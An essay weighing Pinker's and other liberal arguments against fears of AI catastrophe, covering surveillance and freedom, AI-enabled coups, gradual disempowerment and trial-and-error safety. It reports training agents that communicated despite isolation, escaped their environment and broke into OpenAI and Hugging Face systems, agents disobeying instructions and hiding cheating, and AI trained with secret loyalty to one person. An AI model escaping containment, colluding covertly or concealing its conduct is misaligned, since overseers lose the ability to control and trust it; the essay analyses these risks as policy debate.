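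That part of the case has not lasted. The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The same general-purpose models write software and hold conversations. Few people would call them idiot savants, though they are still much better at some things than at others.

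This does not refute Pinker's distinction between intelligence and motivation, which never depended on machines staying weak. His remark that no program had "made a move toward taking over the lab" has held up less well. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that in July 2026 OpenAI was training a group of agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, got out of the training environment, and broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told them.

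Sceptics have a reasonable reading of the recent incidents. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) attributes them mostly to poor oversight and engineering, which companies can fix with ordinary measures such as better isolation and constant monitoring. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two longtime critics of environmental prophecies of doom, finds little sign that the agents acted of their own volition. But it also says that the agents disobeyed instructions and covered up cheating, and that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

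Pinker's argument depends on machines being correctable, not harmless, and here somebody did correct them. An outside organisation noticed the intrusion and reported it, which is how an open society is supposed to work. The incident gives less support to his claim that a designer would test a system before handing over control. The agents did their damage during training, before anyone had decided to release them, and the designer didn't notice. Pinker was right that a capable machine would be good at interpreting what people mean, but a machine can understand an instruction and still disobey it.

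### The exchange of autumn 2026

Ball dates the latest public alarm to September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Pinker posted sceptical remarks on social media, and on 20 September Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Alexander (not the critic of Popper's dichotomy) is a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which companies race to build AI far more capable than people.

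In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined on 26 September to take part in a debate. He said such debates are a poor way of finding the truth because they reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward put-downs. He praised Alexander warmly and denied having attacked him, but called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", including the one in which AI turns our bodies into paperclips.

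Pinker also made concessions in the letter, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on it. He admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release their products so recklessly. He also noted the irony that many of the people driving the race came from the community that had been warning about it. He said he took three dangers seriously: bioterrorism, cyberattacks, and AI agents without adequate constraints. He wanted to address them through careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

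Pinker's admission that the companies are reckless weakens his argument more than his admission that the models are good. In 2019 he described AI as a technology that engineers test before use and constantly adjust for safety, and his confidence that nobody would hand control to an untested machine rested on that description. If the companies are reckless, the description is partly wrong. He can still recommend that institutions oversee these companies and argue that an open society has the means to do it, but most people who fear runaway AI would agree. His position on bioterrorism has also shifted, at least in emphasis. In 2019 he named home-made bioweapons among the supposed threats that tech prophets used to sow panic. He might fairly say that a danger can be serious without being existential, and that AI has since changed what an amateur could attempt.

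Alexander answered soon afterwards, starting with Pinker's objection that intelligence is not a single quantity. He called it common sense that GPT-6, OpenAI's current generation of models, is more intelligent than GPT-3, and saw no reason why improvement should stop just short of the human level. He pointed out that Pinker had doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and had been wrong each time. In the 2022 debate, the sceptics emphasized a problem that the models of the time could not solve: if you put two trophies on a table and add another, how many are there? GPT-4 later solved it easily.

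Alexander also cites evidence that mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats, birds and primates. Among AI models, he cites a finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in scores on a given test. He compares Pinker's objection to a 2017 joke paper, which argued that machines could never be larger than people because size has many dimensions. A tall, thin person may be neither larger nor smaller than a short, fat one, but a cruise ship is larger than both.

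This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent than a human" is a meaningless phrase, but less so to Pinker's other point, that knowledge of the world comes only from observation and experiment. The most startling recent results are in mathematics, where proofs don't require experiments. It is still unclear how far faster thinking can make up for slow experiments in fields such as biology, and scenarios in which an AI suddenly overpowers everyone depend on the answer.

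Pinker (2026) replied at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opened with one ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI infects most of the world's people with engineered germs in 2030 and hunts down the survivors with drones. He noted that Alexander had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026) quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points" in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that grades both men's arguments in Rand's voice.

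This complaint has some merit. Nobody can count how often civilisations that built thinking machines have died out, so the figures rest on judgement. Pinker had made a related complaint in 2023, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that people who fear AI build long chains of reasoning out of dubious assumptions. Each uncertain step does make the conclusion less likely. If a catastrophe takes five independent steps and each is 50% likely, the chance of all five is about 3%. But if each step is 80% likely, the chance is about 33%, the top of Alexander's range. So the number of steps alone doesn't determine how likely a catastrophe is, and calling the danger "chimerical" is also an estimate, a very low one.

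Robbins also reports that Pinker still sees a safeguard in the machines' dependence on people for chips and electricity. Alexander expects people to hand over that control themselves, because the machines will be useful. Dependence protects us only while we are willing and able to withdraw our help, and Pinker's own remark about reckless companies makes it harder to assume that we will be. The two men disagree more about people than about machines, and their disagreement returns to the question *Tech Prophecy* raised about whether a free society will say no in time.

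Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. According to Robbins, both think AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and neither wants to ban it, though Alexander sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research fails. Alexander also wants limits on computing power and, according to the Chinese report, an international agreement to slow AI development. Pinker's list of safeguards includes making companies liable for the harm they cause.

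### The Popperian objection to prophecy

Some followers of Popper have a more general objection, which would apply even if Pinker were wrong about how machines work. The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that forecasts of doom describe problems we can already see but leave out solutions nobody has thought of yet. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population would always tend to outgrow the food supply, and he could not have accounted for fertilisers and plant breeding methods that had not been invented. On this view, forecasts that AI will destroy us are historicist prophecies, and Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge rules them out.

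The usual reply uses Popper's own distinction between prophecies and conditional forecasts. A warning can describe what may happen if we build a machine that resists being switched off and have not yet learned how to prevent this. Because our lack of knowledge is one of the conditions, the warning does not predict what anyone will discover.

The reply works for Russell's argument, which has this form, but less well for dates and percentages. *AI 2027* named 2027 as the most likely year for its scenario when it was published. Anyone who names a year, or says that AI has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, must guess what researchers will discover and what governments will decide. Even so, *AI 2027* has another ending, in which people slow down and keep control, so it does not claim that history has only one course.

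The objection also applies to optimists, because if nobody can know which discoveries are coming, nobody can know that a discovery that would prevent disaster will come in time. Deutsch accepts this. He holds that people can solve any problem the laws of physics allow them to, but he does not promise that they will. A Popperian is therefore no more justified in assuming that an open society will control AI than Alexander is in assuming that it won't.

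### Deutsch on controlling a thinking machine

Deutsch makes a further argument in his own chapter of *Possible Minds*. He distinguishes today's AI, which carries out tasks, from a machine that could think as people do, by inventing new explanations and criticising them. He argues that such a machine would be a person, whatever it was made of, and that fixing its goals in advance or training it to obey through reward and punishment would enslave it. This would also be self-defeating, because a mind that cannot question its purposes cannot be fully creative, and because slaves have good reason to rebel. He thinks we should raise thinking machines as we should raise children, as members of an open society with the same rights as everyone else.

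People often mention Pinker and Deutsch together as optimists about AI, but their views are nearly opposite and cannot both be true of the same machine. Pinker is calm because he thinks the machine has no wishes of its own. Robbins reports that in November Pinker called concern for the suffering of machines "depraved". Deutsch thinks there is no need to worry because a true thinking machine would have its own wishes and could be reasoned with.

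I think the best liberal reply to Deutsch starts from Popper's problem of controlling the controller. An open society already limits what persons may do, and it lets nobody, however wise, hold power that others cannot check or take away. Nobody thinks a president is a slave because voters can dismiss her. A society could grant a thinking machine every right that Deutsch wants for it and still refuse to let it run the electricity grid without supervision. This argument defends overseeing what the machine does, but not designing a person to want what its makers want. If Deutsch is right about what such a machine would be, that part of his objection stands.

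## Whether freedom depends on norms or on technology

A society can correct problems with its technology only while people are free to point them out. Pinker claims in *Tech Prophecy* that differences in norms and institutions, not technology, account for almost all the variation in freedom of thought between countries and periods. His confidence that an open society can control its technology rests on this claim, because people could not rely on those norms if technology could weaken them.

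### Pinker's two comparisons

Pinker argues that Western societies have become freer over the centuries as their technology advanced, which suggests that new technology does not mainly help rulers silence people. The Inquisition condemned heretics, and governments jailed Enlightenment thinkers, when people still wrote with quills. Britain jailed the philosopher Bertrand Russell for his pacifist opinions during the First World War, when wireless was the newest way to send a message. In the 1950s, when a computer filled a room, hundreds of liberal writers and scholars suffered professionally for their views. By 2019, comedians were calling the American president a moron on television every night.

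Pinker also argues that Western countries with the newest technology rank highest in indexes of democracy and human rights, while many poorer countries under strongmen rank near the bottom. In his view, repression has never needed much equipment. Dissidents who want influence have to reach many people, so the police can find them through their contacts, and a dictator can punish anyone who fails to denounce a neighbour. Rich democracies, meanwhile, have long been able to put a government camera in every bar and bedroom but have not done so.

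Some past warnings were as bad as Pinker says. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told Pinker's class of graduate students not to work on speech recognition, saying its only conceivable use was government surveillance. Millions of people now use it to dictate messages.

Pinker thinks freedom needs protecting. He worries that American criminal law has so many vague offences that a prosecutor can find something to charge almost anyone with, and he would like campaigners against surveillance to attack these legal powers instead. But surveillance makes vague laws far more dangerous, because a prosecutor has to search a person's records to find an offence, and software can search everyone's records.

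### What the comparisons leave open

Pinker describes a "lack of a correlation" between technology and repression, but his comparison of countries shows a negative correlation, since the countries with the most technology are the freest. That doesn't establish how technology affects freedom. Wealth may explain both, because rich countries can afford new machines and, as many political scientists have argued since the 1950s, find it easier to stay democratic. Freedom may also help to produce technology, since people have less reason to invent things where a ruler can seize what they make. Either effect could hide some harm that technology does to freedom.

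A tool may also matter only in the hands of a government that wants to use it. Suppose four countries have these scores for freedom, out of 100:

| | Little surveillance technology | Advanced surveillance technology |
|---|---|---|
| Government tolerates critics | 90 | 90 |
| Government wants to silence critics | 40 | 20 |

The difference between governments accounts for about 95% of the variation in these scores. Pinker's claim is therefore true of this imaginary world, but the fear he wants to dismiss is also justified, because the technology halves the freedom of everyone who lives under the repressive government. Citizens of the tolerant countries also have reason to fear the technology, since a later, repressive government may inherit the cameras.

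### Freedom since 2019

The most recent measures support Pinker's view of what causes repression, but they are much less reassuring than the ones he had. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, rates countries using the judgements of over 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50% in 2005. Freedom of expression was getting worse in 44 countries, up from 7 in 2005.

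Denmark, Sweden and Norway have the highest scores, as Pinker would expect of rich, technically advanced countries. China is near the bottom, although it is a leading producer of AI. The United States is no longer a good example for Pinker. Its score fell by 24% in a single year, and it dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented*.

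Yet Nord and colleagues attribute the American decline mainly to a president gathering power and a legislature failing to restrain him, neither of which required AI. This fits Pinker's account of how freedom is lost. The decline also shows how quickly institutions can weaken, which matters to anyone relying on them to control a new technology.

Freedom House, an American organisation that produces its own country ratings, reports a similar trend. Its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) counts 54 countries where rights got worse and 35 where they improved. Only 21% of people now live in countries Freedom House rates Free, down from 46%, though much of that fall came when it downgraded India.

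*Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), Freedom House's survey of the internet, reports that online freedom fell in 16 of 38 countries in the year to May 2026 and rose in 8. Freedom House had paused its coverage of another 34 countries, so these figures don't describe the whole world. The biggest fall was in Iran, where the authorities killed thousands of people during protests in January 2026 and cut off the internet for 20 days. After the United States and Israel attacked the country in February, the authorities cut most people off for about 88 days, the longest national shutdown the survey has recorded. They later sold access to the global internet at five times the usual price to customers who agreed to let the state watch them.

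The two largest improvements, in Bangladesh and the Gambia, came after people removed repressive rulers. Bangladesh had its first year without a shutdown since 2016, though its networks were much the same as when the old government was switching them off. This is good evidence for Pinker's view, but the interim government also used some of its predecessor's methods, and more than 280 Bangladeshi journalists faced politicised charges in May 2026.

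According to Re: Russia's account of work by Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, democracy is now declining more slowly than it did in the twentieth century, and usually with less violence. This is somewhat reassuring, but less violence may be a sign of better control. An MIT economist told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) that autocracies may come to look less violent because they can discourage unrest before it starts.

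### Whether surveillance stops protest

China is the obvious place to test this, because its government wants to prevent protest and can buy the best equipment. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched news records of local unrest with the contracts of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms. They found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies, including one for a system to recognise at least 30 million people.

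When unrest in a prefecture (a large district) rose by one standard deviation, its agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen beforehand, which suggests that the agencies were reacting to the unrest. The researchers repeated the test using only the unrest that local weather would predict, which helps to rule out some other local change that caused both the protests and the purchases. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

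Security agencies buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so counting later protests would not show whether the purchases worked. The researchers instead looked at weather that usually brings people onto the streets. Such weather led to less unrest in prefectures where the agencies had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the result is probably not due to some places being more modern.

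The main weakness is that the record of unrest comes from news reports. A government that watches people closely may also be better at keeping their protests out of the news, so some protests may have happened without appearing in the data. The researchers found much the same reaction to several kinds of unrest, which makes censorship an unlikely explanation for the purchases, but this doesn't settle whether the purchases reduced unrest.

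Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main thing keeping China stable. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) points out that recorded dissent there has kept rising. In 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy censorship, and some people openly criticised the national leadership. Better facial recognition does not stop people being angry about unpaid wages and demolished homes.

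Both findings can be true. If protests rose from 60 to 80 in a year but would have reached 100 without the cameras, surveillance prevented a fifth of the protests that would have happened. Surveillance can therefore make protest harder without making it impossible, and nobody has shown that it can stop protest across a whole country.

Carrozza and colleagues think the danger is greater in countries that are still becoming autocratic. China built its system over decades on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations. A government without such a network can now buy some of the same control as a package. CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, cites estimates that Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia have each spent over $350 million on Chinese "safe city" surveillance programmes. Beraja and colleagues also found that Chinese firms were about three times as likely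 to begin exporting after they won security contracts in places that had recently seen unrest.

Democracies buy such systems too, but their citizens have more ways to object. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 12* reports that Indian police used camera vans to match young protesters' faces against police databases, and that activists have challenged the practice in court. If the courts stop it, that will be an example of the feedback Pinker relies on.

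Prediction also has a limit that better cameras don't remove. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian observe that any system that labels people as risky must trade off missing opponents against flagging innocent people. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are organising resistance, and a system flags 90% of them and only 1% of everyone else. The police get a list of 900 organisers and about 100,000 people who aren't involved. A ruler who doesn't mind injustice could harass them all, but people who expect harassment whatever they do have less reason to obey.

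### Rulers and the people who can refuse

A defender of Pinker can accept all this and still say that norms come first. The best reply is that norms may depend on people's power to refuse their rulers, which AI could take away. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to pay taxes, and any of them can refuse. In 1920, right-wing officers seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp head of the German government. Civil servants would not cooperate, workers went on strike across the country, and Kapp gave up within days.

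We can't use Pinker's historical comparisons to measure how much rulers' dependence on large numbers of people matters. Rulers in every country he compares depended on many people, so this explains hardly any of the differences between those countries. Oxygen likewise explains almost none of the difference between houses that burn down and houses that don't, because every house has it, but removing it would still make a great deal of difference.

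Pinker says that democratic governments lack "the will and the means" to watch everybody, but AI may supply the means. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff for 16 million people. At the same rate, the United States would need about 1.9 million. Governments could already record conversations on this scale, but they could not find enough people to listen to them, and software can now read the transcripts.

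Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) apply this reasoning to the seizure of power in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They consider three ways in which a small group might do without other people's consent:

- A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the head of state personally. Orders that a human army would refuse would then meet no resistance.
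- Somebody at an AI company might train a system to serve that person secretly. If engineers used it to build later systems, it could pass the loyalty on, and armies might buy those systems without knowing.
- The leaders of one company or government project might keep the most capable systems to themselves, and so plan, persuade and break into computers far better than anyone who might oppose them.

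An AI system would be most useful for a coup if it served its owner perfectly, so the danger of a coup does not depend on a runaway machine. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI systems refuse to help with unlawful seizures of power, that outsiders test them for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole use of the most powerful ones. Liberals can easily support these measures because they apply the separation of powers to AI.

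One objection is that human refusal has never been a very reliable safeguard. Soldiers have fired on crowds many times, and plenty of coups have succeeded with human troops. An AI trained to obey the constitution might refuse unconstitutional orders more dependably than a frightened conscript. This is a real possibility, but whoever trains the system would then control the safeguard. Rulers have had to win over thousands of soldiers separately, whereas a single change to a widely used model could affect every copy.

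A company attempting a coup would also need hardware, because a few hundred people with excellent software can't hold a city without robots or troops. Armies buy equipment through slow procedures that involve many officials, and rival companies and governments would have AI of their own. A sudden coup by a company is therefore much less likely than abuse of power by a government that already has an army. Such a government needs only to reduce its dependence on people, which it can do gradually.

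### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control with no plot at all. In their account, economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because people choose to, and partly because these systems can't run without them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and recruits. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and the process might go like this:

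1. Firms replace workers with AI, and wages fall as a share of income.
2. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so they have less reason to listen to workers.
3. The companies spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying and on the media that shape what people want.
4. Voters find it harder to change course, because the economy and the public debate both push the other way.

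Society could find that it can't refuse the technology even if every step were legal and every system did what its owner asked. Wiener feared something like the first step of this kind of runaway when he compared automation to the steam shovel. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick similarly argues that AI would gradually corrode liberal democracy by working as intended, because it would amplify the concentration of capital already under way.

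Oil-rich countries provide a partial test of whether freedom depends on norms. A government funded by oil depends less on taxing its people, and political scientists have long argued that this helps autocrats stay in power. Saudi Arabia has one of V-Dem's lowest scores, but Norway, which also has a great deal of oil, has one of the highest. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil, and its citizens decided through their parliament what to do with the money. This strongly supports Pinker, because it shows that good institutions can survive a government's reduced need for tax. However, Norway still needs workers, officials and soldiers, and AI might one day replace them too.

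Democracies also look after many people they do not need for work or war, such as pensioners and disabled people. They do so partly from principle, as Pinker would say, but pensioners have votes, and most have children who work. Nobody knows how generous a society would be if hardly anyone had bargaining power.

Another objection is that if AI systems really did what people asked, people could ask them what was happening and how to stop it, and then vote accordingly. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries that understood the trend would still have to compete, and one that protected its workers might fall behind one that didn't. But governments have sometimes overcome this kind of pressure, for example by agreeing to ban the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so the outcome isn't inevitable.

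There is little evidence that any of this has started. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese security agencies which bought more facial-recognition technology later hired fewer police and shifted toward skilled desk workers. This is the substitution both arguments predict, on a small scale, but the agencies still needed desk workers, who can also refuse orders.

### Fear as a liberal motive

Pinker treats dread of technology as foreign to liberalism, but the political theorist Judith Shklar (1928–1992), whose Jewish family fled Latvia when she was a child, thought liberalism began with dread. In her essay *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989), she started with an evil that everyone recognises, cruelty and the fear it causes, rather than an ideal that everyone should pursue. She argued that political freedom exists to prevent that evil. By cruelty, she meant above all the strong deliberately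 inflicting pain on the weak.

Shklar thought that some officials will always abuse their power unless stopped, however good their country's traditions are. She therefore wanted to divide power among many groups and give citizens the means to defend themselves. On this view, fear is compatible with trust in liberal institutions, because people build and maintain those institutions out of fear. A liberal who reads about facial recognition and thinks first of the secret police, or who asks what a tyrant could do with an army of obedient machines, is doing what Shklar recommended.

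The analogy works less well for runaway AI. A machine that floods a town to keep a reservoir at a set level is not cruel in Shklar's sense, because it does not mean to hurt anyone. A liberal could still reasonably extend her suspicion of power that nobody can check to a machine. But she also relied on the record of what governments had done again and again, and there is no such record for machines that escape control. It would be a mistake to treat that history as evidence for a danger that people can only reason about.

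Shklar's fear also applies to a government that takes new powers to protect its people from AI, because its officials will be as tempted as any others to misuse those powers.

### Bertram and Grossman

After the resignation at Anthropic had put human extinction in the news, the liberal philosopher Bertram (2026) wrote in *Into the darkness?* on 21 September that he did not know how real the threat was. He worried more that humanity would survive and AI would be "a means of endless tyranny". People who want to resist a government have to find one another, argue and plan. If software analyses all their messages as they send them, the police can arrive before they have a plan. Even private decency might become impossible. Some Germans hid people from the Nazis, but a family that did so today might give itself away through its heating use and shopping.

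His picture resembles the governing machine that worried Wiener, except that it would work by watching individuals instead of predicting how the population as a whole behaves. It is also a reply to Pinker. Police could always track down influential dissidents, as Pinker says, but they could not watch everyone who might one day shelter one.

Bertram assumes, though, that surveillance would be nearly perfect. The Chinese protests and the number of false alarms both count against this, at least for now. Calling tyranny "endless" is also a prophecy in Popper's sense, an unconditional prediction about history. Bertram partly admits this when he says that institutions still stand in some rulers' way and that old age will remove others. The conditional version of the worry is stronger. Tyrannies have usually ended because a ruler died or supporters changed sides, and if a regime needed very few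 supporters, fewer people could change sides.

In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, the political scientist Grossman (2026) makes a liberal case against dwelling on extinction. He grants that the risk deserves some attention, but argues that societies already have proven ways to deal with disruptive technologies, and that talk of an apocalypse suits people who would rather not use them. Many of the harms he describes come from people trusting AI too much. For example, he says that the American military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran and bombed an elementary school, killing over 100 children.

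Pinker would agree with much of this, since it makes human conduct and institutions the problem. But the same facts can also support the larger fears, so those fears aren't necessarily a distraction. Grossman also cites Israeli officers who said they felt absolved of killing civilians because a machine had picked the targets. Soldiers can refuse an order only if they think the choice is theirs. A ruler could therefore use a machine that was often wrong to weaken the check that refusal provides, long before any machine could replace soldiers.

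## Learning from mistakes when a mistake may be final

In Popper's piecemeal reform, a government learns from its policies only if it lets some of them fail, and the people who live under a failed policy suffer for it. Popper accepted this harm because nobody knows enough to get everything right the first time. The same reasoning is a reason to expect that an open society will learn to control its technology, but it holds only if somebody survives each mistake and can do better next time.

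### Trial and error as a way to safety

Aaron Wildavsky (1930–1993), an American political scientist, applied this way of thinking to dangerous technology. On 1 April 1979, four days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, he wrote to the magazine *American Scientist* to defend an earlier article of his against the obvious objection. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) described his opponents' rule as "No trials without guarantees against error". People can't do anything new if they may not act until they know how things will turn out. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

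He argued that a technology becomes safe through use. The first models are rarely reliable, but users discover the faults and makers correct them. If nobody builds the first generation, makers can't use its faults to improve the second. Like Popper, he valued democracy less for choosing good rulers than for "throwing the rascals out". He also argued that doing nothing is a choice with its own dangers. He thought the risks of nuclear power should be compared with those of other energy that people could afford, and that paying extra for the alternatives would hurt the poor most.

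In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting a danger and preventing it, with resilience, the ability to recover from whatever happens. Resilience takes wealth, knowledge and a variety of methods, so that one failure doesn't bring down everything. He thought governments relied far too much on anticipation. One of his reasons, according to the website Contemporary Thinkers, was that if regulators ban a slightly toxic chemical that people have used for decades, manufacturers may replace it with one that nobody knows much about.

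Forbidding a trial also has victims, though they are hard to see. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives and kill 50 people each year, the latter through an undiscovered side effect. A regulator who delays the drug for three years to look for side effects prevents 150 deaths and allows 3,000. The families of the 3,000 will never know that a drug could have helped, whereas the families of the 150 would have known whom to blame.

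*When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, explains why this is a liberal argument. In a free, decentralised society, many people take small risks in different directions. Some of these risks end badly, and everyone else learns where the danger is without anyone planning the search.

But the people harmed may not be the ones who chose the risk. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, objected that Wildavsky counted total benefits and harms but paid little attention to who received which. Vague future benefits are unlikely to comfort people whose lives depend on somebody else's errors. Short also pointed out that many "new" hazards were there all along, and that scientists often discover them because governments pay for careful monitoring, which is a form of anticipation. Katzman (1988), reviewing Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety*,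 accepted that rich societies are safer than poor ones on the whole, but not that every increase in wealth helps. People in Utah, for example, lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada.

Wildavsky allowed exceptions. According to Short, he preferred anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) described a world so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. People in such a world, they wrote, would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". Those who fear runaway AI describe a danger that is hard to predict and impossible to recover from. By Wildavsky's criteria, the difficulty of predicting it favours resilience, while the impossibility of recovery favours anticipation.

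His preference for variety also counts against some current uses of AI. He wrote in 1979 that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry. Backups protect people only if they fail independently, and a thousand companies running copies of the same model may all have the same fault.

### How accidents became rarer

Pinker offers good evidence that people can learn to make technology safe. In the early twentieth century, Western societies tolerated high death rates at work, at home and in transport. All three rates have since fallen by more than 95% from their peaks, and often by 99%.

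Pinker attributes the fall to feedback. As people came to value life more highly, governments collected accident statistics, which they and engineers used to introduce regulations, safety devices and better designs. Later statistics showed whether the changes had worked. He even counts silly rules, such as the ban on using a mobile phone near a petrol pump, as evidence of how obsessed with safety these societies have become. He complains that people who warn about AI write as if none of this had happened.

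The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how such feedback works and the deaths it can involve. In January 1954, a Comet broke up in the air, killing 35 people. The airline grounded the others while engineers guessed at the causes and made changes, then returned them to service in March. Two weeks later, another broke up, killing 21 people. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked from fatigue. Designers have allowed for this fatigue ever since.

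It took two crashes for anyone to find the fault, but other aircraft, other engineers and a public that wanted answers remained. The accidents in Pinker's statistics were also all small enough for society to survive, and they were frequent and similar enough to count. The figures are strong evidence about accidents of that kind, but very little evidence about a single accident that society might not survive. They also measure the decline from a peak, so someone who accepts all of them could still expect AI to become very safe eventually, but after some dangerous decades.

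### When nobody is left to learn

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that humanity can't rely on trial and error for existential risks, because "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He called a disaster "endurable" if its victims could eventually recover, even from a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, and "terminal" if they could not. He added that people developed their habits and institutions for handling danger through experience with epidemics, wars and industrial accidents, so those habits and institutions may not suit a danger that nobody has lived through.

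His earliest man-made example is the first atomic test, in 1945. Some of the physicists had worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They couldn't safely find out by trial, so they relied on calculation. Wildavsky saw a weakness in this method. If experience is unsafe, "only theory is left", and the list of evils that might conceivably happen is endless. The physicists had one definite question and a good theory to answer it with, but nobody yet has a comparable theory of what a large neural network will do.

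A simple example shows how much depends on whether people can recover. Suppose a company deploys a series of AI systems. The first has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and engineers learn enough from each deployment to cut the chance by a fifth, to 8%, then 6.4%, and so on. If people can recover from every accident, the number they should expect over the whole series is

0.1 + 0.08 + 0.064 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5

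Half an accident is a low price for a technology that ends up almost perfectly safe, and Wildavsky would have every reason to go ahead. Now suppose that the first accident is final. People survive only if every deployment goes well, so their chance of surviving is

0.9 × 0.92 × 0.936 × … ≈ 0.6

The chance of ruin is about 40%. The engineers are just as good and learn just as fast as before, and each system is exactly as likely to fail. (The figure is lower than 0.5 only because ruin can't happen twice.)

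This calculation favors trial and error by assuming that engineers learn from deployments that go well. If Wildavsky's claim that "Without error there is no learning" were strictly true, the risk would stay at 10% per deployment until the ruinous error happened. The chance of ruin would be 65% after ten deployments and 88% after twenty.

The best reply to Bostrom is that engineers learn a great deal from tests, near misses and small failures. If the first ten systems are too weak, or too well contained, for an accident to be final, the risk has fallen to about 1.1% by the eleventh, and the chance of ruin over all the later systems together is only about 5%. Popper liked to say that science lets our theories die in our place, since critics can reject a bad idea before anyone acts on it. Testing a machine in a sealed environment follows the same principle. It works if the containment holds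 and if weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. People who worry about misalignment doubt both conditions, especially the second, because a system that could not overpower its operators gives little evidence of what it would do if it could.

Whether a mistake is final also depends on what else people have invented. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks whether researchers will ever discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple procedures that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. A germ that would devastate one population may not harm an immune one, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if a working shield already exists. Developing the defence first can therefore sometimes make an otherwise final mistake recoverable. Nielsen suspects that a few recipes might allow no defence. His extreme example is an easy way to make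 a large black hole on Earth, which he considers logically possible but implausible.

Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the only safeguard left was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Popper also wanted small decisions, but his approach did not require all of them to be correct.

### What waiting costs

Waiting until the risk is lower is an obvious response to this kind of danger. But as Wildavsky saw, waiting has drawbacks, and we can say roughly when they are worth accepting.

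Let p be the chance of ruin if people go ahead now, and q the chance if they first wait T years. Suppose each year of waiting loses a share g of everything the future is worth. Going ahead now keeps 1 − p of that value on average, while waiting keeps (1 − q)(1 − Tg). If q is small, waiting is better when

p − q > T × g (approximately)

If each year of delay reduces the future's value by 1%, a five-year delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of ruin by at least about five percentage points, for example from 10% to 5%. If each year reduces the future's value by 3%, the delay has to cut the chance of ruin by about fifteen points, so it could never be worthwhile when the risk starts at 10%.

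People who agree about how dangerous the machines are can still disagree about how much a delay loses. Someone who cares equally about all future generations, and thinks humanity might last a billion years, believes that a year's delay loses about a billionth of the future. A ten-year delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of ruin by more than one in a hundred million. Someone who counts only people alive today will consider which of them will die during those ten years.

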